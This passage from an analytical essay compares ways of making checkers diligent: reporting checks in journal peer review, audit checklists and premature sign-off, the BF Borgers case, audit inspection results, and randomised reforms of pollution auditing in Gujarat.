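which ranges from about nothing to 30 points. The trials also used different lists of items, and Speich and colleagues looked at the published articles while Blanco and colleagues looked at the first revision.

Six of the 24 papers had no revision to score because the journal rejected them after review. Blanco and colleagues gave each of these a final score of 8 − b, where b was its score before review. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported paper is an editorial success. Oddly, this rule gives worse rejected papers higher final scores. But it did not create the result, since the adjusted difference was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 papers that authors revised.

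The difference falls to almost nothing (0.03) only under the worst-case assumption that all three rejected papers in the comparison group would have reached full marks and the three in Blanco's group would not have changed. That is unlikely, since eight of the nine revised papers in his group improved and none of those in the comparison group reached full marks.

In raw counts, the nine revised papers in Blanco's group gained a total of about 22 items, while the nine in the comparison group gained four, three of them because ordinary reviewers had asked. Blanco spent an average of 87 minutes on each of his 12 papers, or roughly an hour for every item gained beyond what usual review achieved.

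### What else the expert had

Responsibility was only one of several differences between the assigned checker and the reminder, so we can't conclude that assigning responsibility works where a reminder fails. Blanco knew the guideline unusually well, spent almost an hour and a half on it for each paper, and did not have to judge anything else about the research. His requests were specific enough for authors to act on immediately. However, they reached authors the same way as any other reviewer's comments, in the editor's decision letter.

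He also had a strong reason to care, since he was testing his own intervention and would presumably have been disappointed if authors had kept leaving things out. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how an indifferent person would do the same job. The editors also knew which papers he had checked, and they may have pressed those authors harder.

Other trials of additional experts have given less clear results. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials at the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica, in which adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98). In two trials of a reporting checklist at the same journal, the improvement was 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61). The statistical reviewer seems to have helped more than the checklist, but the intervals overlap substantially and the same research team ran all the trials.

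In one of those checklist trials, published by Cobo and colleagues in 2011, a senior statistician did an additional review using reporting guidelines, so it was closer to Blanco's trial than to an email reminder. Speich and colleagues cite both trials as showing a strong improvement. But Blanco and colleagues describe the effect in Cobo's trial as slightly positive and smaller than expected, which fits Bruce and colleagues' combined figure better. Appointing an expert evidently doesn't guarantee a gain as large as the one in Blanco's trial.

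To isolate the effect of responsibility, a journal could give two groups of reviewers the same guideline, training, time and pay. It would ask one group to keep the guideline's items in mind, and tell each reviewer in the other group that they would be held responsible for whether the published paper contained them. If the second group did much better, differences in knowledge or time could not explain it.

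### Junior researchers with a structured tool

A study of inexperienced checkers gives better evidence for procedure itself. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial report. After an online course, each checked one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer.

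COBPeer breaks eight parts of the CONSORT guideline into small yes-or-no questions that the user must answer, such as whether the paper describes a particular detail. The user also compares the main outcome in the paper with the one in the trial register. The tool then writes a report listing what is missing. The researchers asked participants to spend no more than 30 minutes on this but did not time them.

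Chauvin and colleagues compared the junior researchers' answers with the reviews that the same manuscripts had received at 24 journals, where each manuscript had an average of 2.5 reviewers. Pairs of experienced researchers decided which items were inadequate. On average, the junior researchers classified 6.39 of the nine items correctly and the usual reviewers 5.03. The junior researchers caught 86% of the incomplete CONSORT items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers, but raised more false alarms.

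The usual reviewers' score is worse than it looks. Of the 1,071 items across all the manuscripts, 650 had nothing wrong with them, so somebody who never raised a concern would have classified

9 × 650 / 1,071 = 5.46

items per paper correctly. When usual reviewers did raise a concern about an item, it was inadequate in 80 of 211 cases, or 38%. Among all items, the share was 39%. Their comments therefore gave almost no indication of which items were inadequate. For the junior researchers the figure was 352 of 593, or 59%.

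The comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had specifically asked them to check these items and they also had to review the rest of the paper. Some of their apparent false alarms may have been sensible requests for more detail. The junior researchers had only one task and knew they were taking part in a study.

Still, the results for individual items suggest what a structured tool can do. In the table, a false alarm means a checker criticised an adequate item.

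| Item | Junior researchers: problems caught | Junior researchers: false alarms | Usual reviewers: problems caught | Usual reviewers: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| Producing the random sequence | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Hiding upcoming assignments | 82% | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Numbers of patients at each stage | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
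| Change of main outcome | 61% | 23% | 11% | 2% |

The junior researchers did very well on registration, where they mostly had to look for a number. On harms, they criticised 69 of the 71 inadequate papers, but also 44 of the 48 adequate ones. Someone who objected to every paper would have done nearly as well. The same gap had appeared in training, where they got every registration exercise right but only 41% of those on harms. Deciding whether a paper reports side effects adequately takes judgement, and answering the small questions did not give them that judgement.

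False alarms may be acceptable in checks of reporting. A junior researcher would have made five criticisms of a typical paper, three of them right and two wrong. An author can answer an unnecessary request by pointing to the sentence that already contains the information. The same error rate would waste much more time if each criticism took a day to investigate.

COBPeer and the emailed reminder drew on the same guideline, and neither depended on specialists in reporting. But COBPeer users had to answer every question, while reviewers could read the email and do nothing. COBPeer users also had training and no other task, so the required answers may explain only part of their success. Speich and colleagues measured whether the published papers were better, whereas Chauvin and colleagues measured whether the checkers found the problems, and authors might have ignored a COBPeer report too.

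COBPeer's success also doesn't show that the tool works for people who don't care. The participants were volunteers, and 36 of the 167 who registered never finished the course and the review. The dropouts were probably among the less motivated, and a journal that made the tool compulsory would have to rely on such people too.

### Complete reporting and sound research

A paper can report everything and still describe a bad study. Suppose researchers gave a drug to patients who arrived on Mondays and a placebo to those who arrived on Tuesdays. Even if they report this, the comparison is unreliable because Monday's patients may be sicker. A well-run trial, meanwhile, may look suspicious because its authors forgot to include a sentence. Del Mar and Hoffmann warn reviewers that a missing item is not necessarily a major flaw, since the authors may be able to supply it easily.

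The gains from Blanco's check can't be compared with the 30% detection rate in the BMJ's test, because Schroter and colleagues planted errors of method, while Blanco looked for missing information. The trials of statistical reviewers at Medicina Clínica don't allow the comparison either, because their scale also measured how well a paper described the research, not the quality of the research itself. None of these trials tested how many planted errors of method an assigned expert would find.

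The change-of-outcome check comes closest to testing soundness. Researchers who don't find the effect they registered can switch to another outcome that happens to look better, and people who read only the paper may never know. In the COBPeer study, 36 of the 119 manuscripts had such a change. The junior researchers caught 22 and the usual reviewers four. But the junior researchers also wrongly suspected a change in 19 of the other 83 manuscripts, compared with two for the usual reviewers. A simple procedure thus revealed a potentially serious problem that experts mostly missed, although someone with more experience would have to sort the real cases from the false ones.

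Better reporting can also help people detect bad research later, because a reader can object to the Monday patients only if the paper mentions them. But checking the reporting takes reviewers' time, and Blanco and colleagues say that some journal editors worry that reviewers who have to do it will say less about a study's importance and originality. Giving this routine check to someone else, as both Blanco's trial and COBPeer do, avoids that problem if the journal can find the extra person.

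### Signing the review

Journals can also try to make reviewers more careful by having them sign their reviews. Most reviewers are anonymous to the authors, so a careless report does little harm to their reputation except with the editor. Bruce and colleagues combined trials in which journals told some reviewers that the authors or other reviewers would learn their names. Those reviewers' reports scored 0.14 standard deviations higher for quality than the other reports (0.05 to 0.24). This is a small gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the average signed report would be better than about 56% of unsigned ones.

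Signing also made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection, with an odds ratio of 0.56 (0.33 to 0.94). If half of anonymous reviewers would reject a paper, about 36% of named ones would. Named reviewers may have read more fairly, or they may not have wanted to offend colleagues who might later review their own work. The trials could not distinguish these explanations, because nobody established which papers deserved rejection. Many reviewers declined to take part in some of the trials, and those who agreed may have been those most comfortable with signing.

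Anonymity can protect bad motives as well as honest criticism. Aczel (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, notes that some reviewers act in their own interest. A rival may search a paper diligently for faults and then exaggerate them. Signing reviews might discourage that, but it makes reviewers answerable mainly to the authors, who usually want the paper published, rather than to the readers who will rely on it.

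## Checklists and documentation in financial auditing

Auditors have to write down what they tested, found and concluded, and other people then check this record, whereas a journal referee can reach a verdict without recording how. Auditors may also have to find a fault that a manager is deliberately hiding.

### From risk assessment to inspection

In an audit of a tractor manufacturer, for example, the team first meets to discuss the business and where its accounts are most likely to be wrong. If managers get a bonus for reaching a sales target, they may be tempted to invent sales in December. The team therefore draws up an audit programme, a list of tests. One test might be to pick 40 December invoices and compare each with the customer's signed delivery note.

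*Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) describes how large firms then run the audit. A manager or partner approves the programme and a time budget, which sets how many hours the work should take. The staff below them carry out most of the tests, record the evidence in working papers and sign off each step on the programme when they finish it. For the tractor company, the working paper would list the 40 invoices, the date on each delivery note and any that didn't match.

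More senior auditors review the papers, and the partner in charge forms an opinion on the accounts. A second reviewer, usually another partner who took no part in the audit, must approve the work before the firm can issue its report. In the US, PCAOB inspectors later examine some of the files. They inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters.

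Everyone who works on an audit after the first junior depends mainly on the file. A junior who checked all 40 invoices and one who checked ten and made up the rest can hand in the same page. Pierce and Sweeney point out that firms can control an audit's cost much more easily than its quality. Firms can tell from time records within days whether a team has gone over budget, but they may never discover a missed error. Staff therefore have good reason to produce a complete file on time, whether or not they have found what is wrong.

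### Fraud checklists

Before choosing their tests, auditors may go through a list of warning signs of fraud, or red flags, such as managers who have been dishonest with them. In 1989 Pincus found that only half of the auditors in her study used red-flag questionnaires when assessing fraud.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested whether standard tools help auditors assess fraud risk and plan their work. They gave 69 auditors a fraud case that the SEC had pursued and asked them to assess the risk of fraud and design an audit programme. The researchers varied whether auditors had a standard risk checklist, based on the categories in a US auditing standard, and whether they had a standard programme to start from. They compared the planned tests with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

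Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, although the company had committed fraud. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective tests than those without it, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult a specialist, but did not plan better tests. A better checklist might therefore lead auditors to suspect fraud more often without improving the audit, unless someone who knows how to investigate fraud joins the team.

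The experiment used only one case, a fraudulent company, so it cannot show whether the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones. A checklist that lowered auditors' risk ratings for every company would look harmful in this experiment, but it would make their ratings of honest companies more accurate. The auditors without a checklist also knew they had to assess fraud, whereas during a busy audit, an auditor without a checklist might not think about fraud at all.

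A checklist could plausibly make fraud seem less likely by drawing auditors' attention to the signs it lists, when the real clue may be something else, such as delivery notes from ten customers in the same handwriting. Answering every question may also leave auditors feeling that they have dealt with fraud, even if they learned little from the answers.

Irrelevant answers may also weaken the effect of an important one. Suppose that 2% of companies are fraudulent, and that one warning sign is ten times as common among them as among honest companies. When an auditor finds that sign, the probability of fraud rises from 2% to about 17%. If 20 other items on the checklist are equally common in both kinds of company, their answers should not change that figure. But an auditor who sees one "yes" and 20 "no" answers may feel that the company is mostly fine. Psychologists call this dilution. Nehme,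 Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, cite research by Glover in which time pressure led auditors to ignore some of the irrelevant information, which reduced dilution but did not eliminate it.

A dishonest manager can also learn what the auditors check, which is not a problem with a gust lock. Suppose they always test invoices above $100,000. A manager who wants to invent $2 million of sales can write 25 invoices for $80,000 each, and the test will miss them all. If the company has 1,000 December invoices and the auditors pick 40 at random instead, the chance that they pick at least one false invoice is about

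1 − (1 − 25/1,000)^40 = 64%

The manager can still forge the delivery notes, but can't know which ones the auditors will ask for. The PCAOB uses the same idea when it inspects audit firms, choosing some of the areas it reviews in a way meant to be unpredictable. So a rule can deal with part of the problem by requiring a random choice. Asare and Wright want auditors to reason more strategically when the risk of fraud is high, which is harder to write into a rule because an auditor would have to think about how this particular manager might hide something from this audit.

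### Signing off steps early

In auditing, premature sign-off means marking a required step as done without completing it or noting the omission, when no other step covers the same work. For *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (1991), Raghunathan surveyed staff at the eight largest US firms and concluded that the practice was not uncommon but did not appear to be frequent. About 58% had done it at some point in their careers, according to Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues. They also cite a 1997 survey in which 78% of auditors had done it in the previous year.

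Pierce and Sweeney give more detail. In 1999 they sent questionnaires to 316 auditors in their second or third year of training at four of the five largest firms in Ireland, and 130 replied. Of these, 72% admitted to signing off steps early, most of them only rarely, and 24% did it at least sometimes. When the question was about auditors in general, 60% said it happened at least sometimes. The respondents also admitted to other shortcuts:

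| Shortcut | Auditors who took it at least sometimes |
|---|---|
| Accepted a weak explanation from the client | 43% |
| Reviewed the client's documents superficially | 43% |
| Favoured less troublesome items when choosing a sample | 36% |
| Copied last year's documentation without proper regard for changes | 29% |
| Reduced the sample size without noting it | 15% |

Auditors can take the two most common shortcuts without falsifying the record. For example, an auditor who accepts a weak explanation has still asked the question and received an answer, so even a video of the meeting would show the step as done.

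Other shortcuts do make the file misleading. If the tractor company's auditor checks only 20 invoices instead of 40, the chance of picking a false one falls from 64% to 40%. Avoiding troublesome invoices could be worse, because the false ones are probably among them and the file would still show a full sample of 40.

The rates vary a lot between countries. When other researchers asked the same question about premature sign-off, 25% of auditors in the US and 8% in France admitted to it. Some of that difference may come from how willing auditors were to admit it.

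Tight time budgets are an obvious possible cause. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that this general kind of misconduct increased sharply as auditors came to see their budgets as nearly unattainable. Nehme and colleagues mention another study, by Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan, in which premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened but fell when they were extremely tight.

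But budgets can't be the whole explanation. Otley and Pierce had also surveyed auditors in Ireland, and 36% said they at least sometimes reduced the quality of their work to meet a budget. In Pierce and Sweeney's later survey, 19% said so. Yet the share who said they never signed off early also fell, from 40% to 28%. The earlier survey covered only the more senior trainees, but that probably doesn't explain the change, because juniors and seniors gave similar answers in the later one.

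Nehme and colleagues got less clear results when they surveyed 145 auditors at the four largest firms in the UK. Respondents gave no clear answer on whether they signed off steps early under budget pressure, and tended to deny recording work they had not done. The firms collaborated on the survey, which may have made respondents less candid. One experienced manager said that the "massive documentation" might push some juniors to sign off steps early to meet deadlines. If so, a firm that responds to poor audits by requiring more documentation could end up with more false records.

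Many auditors react to a tight budget by working harder, and some work unreported hours in their own time. In Ireland, 37% did this at least sometimes. Their extra effort helps this year's audit but hides that the budget was too small, so next year's team may get the same budget and be less willing to work for free.

In an experiment described in *The Effects of Time Budget Pressure and Intentionality on Audit Supervisors' Response* (2013), audit supervisors were more likely to report a false sign-off if the staff member had been under little time pressure. Staff may therefore face fewer consequences when they have the strongest reason to cut corners.

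### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a US accounting firm with hundreds of public companies as clients and only one audit partner, Benjamin Borgers. According to the SEC (2024), companies used its audits and reviews in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. That is about 50 a month for one partner to supervise. At least 75% of the filings relied on work that did not comply with PCAOB standards.

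The SEC found that Borgers had told staff to copy the working papers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and pass them off as new. The papers described planning meetings that never happened. They also recorded approvals by Borgers and a second reviewer for work that neither had reviewed. One staff member used several usernames to sign off all the papers within seconds, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

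The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it as accountants. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Several people are supposed to check one another's work in an audit, but at BF Borgers one person with the right passwords could create the evidence that they all had. The copying was an extreme version of a fairly common practice, since 29% of the Irish auditors sometimes reused last year's documentation without enough thought, although they presumably did at least some of this year's work.

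Daily Maverick (2024) reported that, despite the false files, the last regulatory review before the SEC brought its case found deficiencies in 100% of the firm's audits. Someone who checks only that every page is there and signed could easily accept a copied file, but an inspector who compares it with the previous year's, or notices that three people signed dozens of pages within seconds, is much harder to fool.

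### The case for standard procedures

BF Borgers falsified its audit steps, so its case is little evidence against carrying them out. If its staff had held the planning meetings and done the tests, even without much enthusiasm, its clients would at least have had an audit.

A standard programme makes auditors look at areas they might otherwise neglect. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asks firms why their audits fall short. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* lists common reasons, including too little attention to areas that seem routine or low-risk and too much reliance on the previous year's work. Required tests can help with the first problem, but they can make the second worse if the team reuses last year's list.

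Standard steps also help juniors, who do much of the testing and may never have seen a fraud. A new auditor may not know that an invoice proves little without evidence of delivery, and a programme that requires the delivery note makes up for this gap in knowledge. Similarly, the junior researchers who checked trial reports with COBPeer did best on questions where the tool specified what information to look for.

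Documentation lets other people check an auditor's work. If the working paper lists 40 invoices, a reviewer can choose five and repeat the test, but not if the auditor wrote only that sales look fine. Pierce and Sweeney found slightly less premature sign-off where auditors reported more documentation, but only in two of ten areas: tests of the client's internal controls and stock counts. The correlations were −0.20 and −0.18, so documentation accounted for at most about 4% of the variation.

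The share of EY's inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, according to CFO Dive. EY attributes its recent results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) notes that the technology changes focused heavily on standardising. Taken at face value, this is an impressive result for standard procedures, although EY also invested in training and moved staff towards the work that needs most judgement.

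### The latest inspection results

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor issued its report without enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. The FRC grades each audit it inspects, and its headline figure is the share that are good or need only limited improvements. For the FRC, the table shows the share that needed more than limited improvements, so a higher percentage means worse results in both countries. The US figures come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

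| Firms | Audits inspected | Deficient (US), or needing more than limited improvements (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2025: Deloitte | 64 | 5% |
| US, 2025: EY | 64 | 5% |
| US, 2025: PwC | 64 | 9% |
| US, 2025: KPMG | 64 | 13% |
| US, 2025: Grant Thornton | 27 | 33% |
| US, 2025: BDO | 29 | 34% |
| UK, 2025/26: six largest firms | 103 | 17% |
| UK, 2025/26: other firms | 13 | 54% |

In the UK, 21% of the 116 audits inspected needed more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (2026) surveyed regulators in 52 jurisdictions and reported that 35% of inspected audits at the six largest international networks had at least one finding.

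These figures are a poor basis for ranking countries, because regulators grade audits differently and mostly choose which ones to inspect. The PCAOB largely picks audits it considers risky and warns that they may not be representative. The FRC also focuses on risk, but this year it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality. This suggests choosing risky audits may not make UK audit quality look much worse than it is.

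In the US, the combined rate for the four biggest firms fell surprisingly sharply, from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and firms can ask the board to remove findings before it publishes a report. The article presents this explanation as speculation because the process is confidential. Still, EY's 5% is weaker evidence for standardisation than it first appears, because both the audits and the inspections may have changed.

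Accounts can be correct even when the audit is deficient. Across the six US firms, about 39 of the 312 inspected audits were deficient, but the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which speaks for the profession, reported only one restatement (a correction to accounts already published) tied to the inspected audits. If an auditor skips the delivery notes at an honest tractor company, the audit is deficient but the sales are real. At a dishonest one, an auditor might check all 40 invoices against well-forged notes, document everything properly and pass the inspection without finding the fraud. The inspection rates therefore give some idea of how often auditors do enough work to justify their opinions, but not of the share of errors and frauds they find.

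## Pay, re-checking and accountability for auditors

An organisation can also change the consequences of careless work without trying to change the checker's attitude. It can pay for accuracy, re-check a sample of the work, or hold someone accountable for the result. Even a checker who cares only about money then has a reason to check carefully. The best test of this idea comes from pollution audits of factories in India, where the auditors had good reasons not to find problems.

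### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could lose it for an inaccurate report. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Proper measurement usually cost more than that, so some auditors presumably never took the readings.

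Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
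- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

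Near the end, the colleges also re-measured at factories under the old system, where auditors had not been told to expect it. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors' figures for dust from boiler chimneys look especially suspicious, because 73% of them fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Someone inventing a number would probably choose one in that range, low enough to pass but not low enough to stand out.

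The new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit from 29% to about 5%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules than at the others. The improvement therefore didn't require finding more honest firms or making firms more honest in general. A firm may have sent different teams to different factories, but this is still some of the best evidence that a procedure can work without conscientiousness. The procedure did rely on a motive, because it gave auditors a financial reason to get the readings right.

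About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

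The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution most, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit. An honest report of a small violation therefore gave a factory little reason to change.

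### Why no single part gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the four parts would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would not have given useful estimates.

The parts also depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work, which weakens the effect of re-measurement. Without re-measurement, an auditor can collect a higher fee and invent the readings as before.

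Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. When it began, reported pollution at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how they would have scored on their first-year readings, so the auditors knew their numbers were being checked. That might have made them more careful even without a bonus.

Gujarat later adopted only some of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and factories have paid a set fee. But as of 2019, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of having experts re-measure on site, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, supported the experiment.) The experiment's 80% fall in false reports is therefore weak evidence for the version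 Gujarat uses.

India's national rules have a similar gap. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random and can bar those who falsify data. It leaves fees to later guidelines. The agency that oversees auditors must monitor their performance, but its listed duties do not include re-measuring a random share of their readings. By June 2026 the government had made third-party environmental audits mandatory for industries, as *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports.

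### When skimping does not pay

Let c be what a checker saves by skimping, q the chance of getting caught, and P the penalty. For someone who cares only about money, skimping does not pay when

q × P > c

Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per factory. If a re-check always exposes invented readings, and one factory in five gets a re-check, the penalty has to exceed

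26,000 / 0.2 = 130,000 rupees

That is nearly three times the fee for the whole audit, so refusing to pay for a false audit would not be enough. Losing the certificate could be enough, because a team may audit up to 15 factories a year.

An auditor who invents readings at every factory is easier to deter. With ten factories he saves 260,000 rupees, but he has only an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping a re-check at all of them. A total penalty of about 291,000 rupees would therefore be enough to deter him, less than a quarter of the combined penalties needed to deter ten auditors who each cheated once.

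The accuracy pay was too small to deter cheating by itself. An auditor in the bottom quarter for accuracy earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than one in the top half, while inventing the readings saved 26,000. Fear of losing future work probably made up the difference. Some auditors may also have wanted to be honest all along, in which case the new rules worked partly by letting them report honestly without losing clients.

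This calculation also assumes that a re-check reveals the truth. Measuring a chimney again gives a fairly good answer, although emissions vary from day to day. Many other checks are harder to verify. Let q now be the chance of a re-check, d the chance that it blames a checker who skimped, and f the chance that it blames one who did the work properly. A careful checker pays c in effort and on average qfP in undeserved penalties, while a careless one pays qdP. So skimping does not pay when

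q × (d − f) × P > c

Suppose a careful code reviewer finds half of all bugs and a careless one finds a fifth, and being careful takes an extra hour per change. A manager re-checks one change in five and penalises reviewers for any bug they missed. (These figures are invented.)

| What the re-check can establish | d | f | Penalty needed, in hours' pay | Careful reviews that lead to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
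| Whether the reviewer did the work | 100% | 0% | more than 5 | none |
| Whether the reviewer missed a bug planted in the change | 80% | 50% | more than 17 | 10% |
| Whether the reviewer missed a real bug, if one change in ten has one | 8% | 5% | more than 167 | 1% |
| Nothing that separates careful from careless reviewers | same as f | same as d | no amount is enough | as many as careless ones |

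In the third case, the manager would have to fine reviewers about a month's wages for a missed bug. A careful reviewer could expect that fine once in every 100 reviews, so few people would take the job. Planting bugs cuts the necessary fine to a tenth, but it still punishes careful people often. Judging reviewers on their results over many reviews is fairer. Out of 50 planted bugs, a careful reviewer would find about 25 and a careless one about 10, and luck would seldom close that gap.

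The last row applies when the second reader has the same blind spots as the first, or when the question has no clear answer. An auditor may have to judge whether a struggling client will survive the next year, and an inspector who disagrees is not necessarily right. Fisher (2017) describes a report that raises the concern that regulators' own biases may lead them to criticise auditors for too little scepticism, pushing auditors into procedures that do not improve audits. Richins, Trotman and Yang (2024) found it puzzling that regulators kept issuing so many negative findings when other evidence suggested that audits were getting better.

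### Judging the process or the outcome

If results depend too much on luck, a supervisor can hold people accountable for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) rather than for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A careful reviewer who misses an obscure bug would then not be penalised.

de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, compared the two in three experiments in which people had to weigh several pieces of information. Process accountability had advantages, but the paper argues against the view that it is always better. One possible reason is that people who expect to explain themselves rely on rules they can put into words. That should help when each clue counts separately, and help less when a clue means something only in combination with others, as the signs of fraud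 often do.

Accountability can also make people worse checkers if they answer to someone who would rather hear good news. *Who's Watching?* reports an experiment in which 47 senior auditors and partners at a large firm judged whether a company could stay in business. They were assigned to a joint audit (in which two firms share the work), an internal review or no review. Those in the joint audit were the least sceptical, although they had another firm to answer to. Each group had only about 16 people, so the result is far from conclusive, but research on real joint audits has not found that they improve quality either. Peer reviewers who signed their reports were likewise less willing to recommend rejection.

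Process accountability also has a practical weakness, because it requires someone to observe the process. A supervisor who looks only at the file is judging the paperwork, and staff at BF Borgers produced paperwork without doing the audits.

### Scepticism that finds nothing

Suppose an auditor notices that several delivery notes have the same handwriting. She spends ten hours following it up and learns that one warehouse clerk fills in all the forms. She was right to look, but she has gone over budget and found no problem. Joseph Brazel, an accounting researcher, and his colleagues call this costly scepticism. They found that supervisors tend to penalise it even when they agree that the auditor acted appropriately.

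The firm and the auditor then have opposite interests. If one such warning sign in 20 leads to a real misstatement, and missing a misstatement costs the firm as much as 1,000 hours of work, a ten-hour follow-up saves the firm 50 hours on average. But 19 times out of 20, the auditor will go over budget and find nothing. If each of those overruns lowers her evaluations by L, a discovery has to benefit her by more than 19L for investigating to be in her interest.

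Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* that rewarding auditors for costly scepticism can backfire. A reward could make auditors more concerned with avoiding the risk to themselves, which left them less sensitive to warning signs and less willing to tell their managers about serious ones. When a supervisor rewarded costly scepticism consistently, however, auditors became less afraid of the risk and more sceptical. This may be because an isolated reward reminds people that investigating is usually bad for them, while consistent rewards change what they expect.

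Brazel told Shipman (2021) that auditors need to feel supported when they pursue warning signs, or "the workplace essentially trains them to avoid investigating potential problems." According to Shipman, supervisors who had worked where junior and senior auditors consulted one another freely were more likely to reward appropriate scepticism. Such rewards therefore depend partly on having supervisors who value careful work, and a firm can't create those supervisors just by announcing a bonus. Even consistent rewards may do little if nearly every warning sign is a false alarm, because auditors will still expect to waste their time.

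### Whether inspection improves audits

PCAOB inspectors re-check financial auditors much as the engineering colleges re-checked pollution auditors, but they examine the audit file and do not usually redo the audit. Researchers cannot assign inspections at random, but they can compare auditors the PCAOB can inspect with auditors in countries whose governments have refused to allow inspections, even of auditors with US-listed clients.

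*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive, and they reported more material weaknesses (serious flaws in a company's financial controls). Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusting their accounts to make profits look better. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so long-standing differences between countries' auditors probably do not explain the results. The results also held in countries with their own audit regulator.

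More warnings are not always better, though, because an auditor who fears inspectors might warn about every struggling client. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* partly answers this objection. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later gave more clients a failing opinion on their controls, including clients that deserved one because their accounts contained errors at the time. Earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve US audits, and the profession has called the programme largely ineffective.

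*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the new oversight applied. Inspections reached different companies at different times, which helps to separate their effect from general changes in the stock market. Investors evidently trusted the figures more, although that does not prove that the figures had become more accurate.

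Inspection therefore probably improves audits, at least in the areas inspectors examine. None of these studies measures how many of the existing frauds the auditors found, so they are much weaker evidence about fraud detection than the Gujarat re-measurements are about false readings.

### Effort that nobody measures

Economists have long warned that when employers pay for work they can measure, employees put less effort into the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers, who may spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

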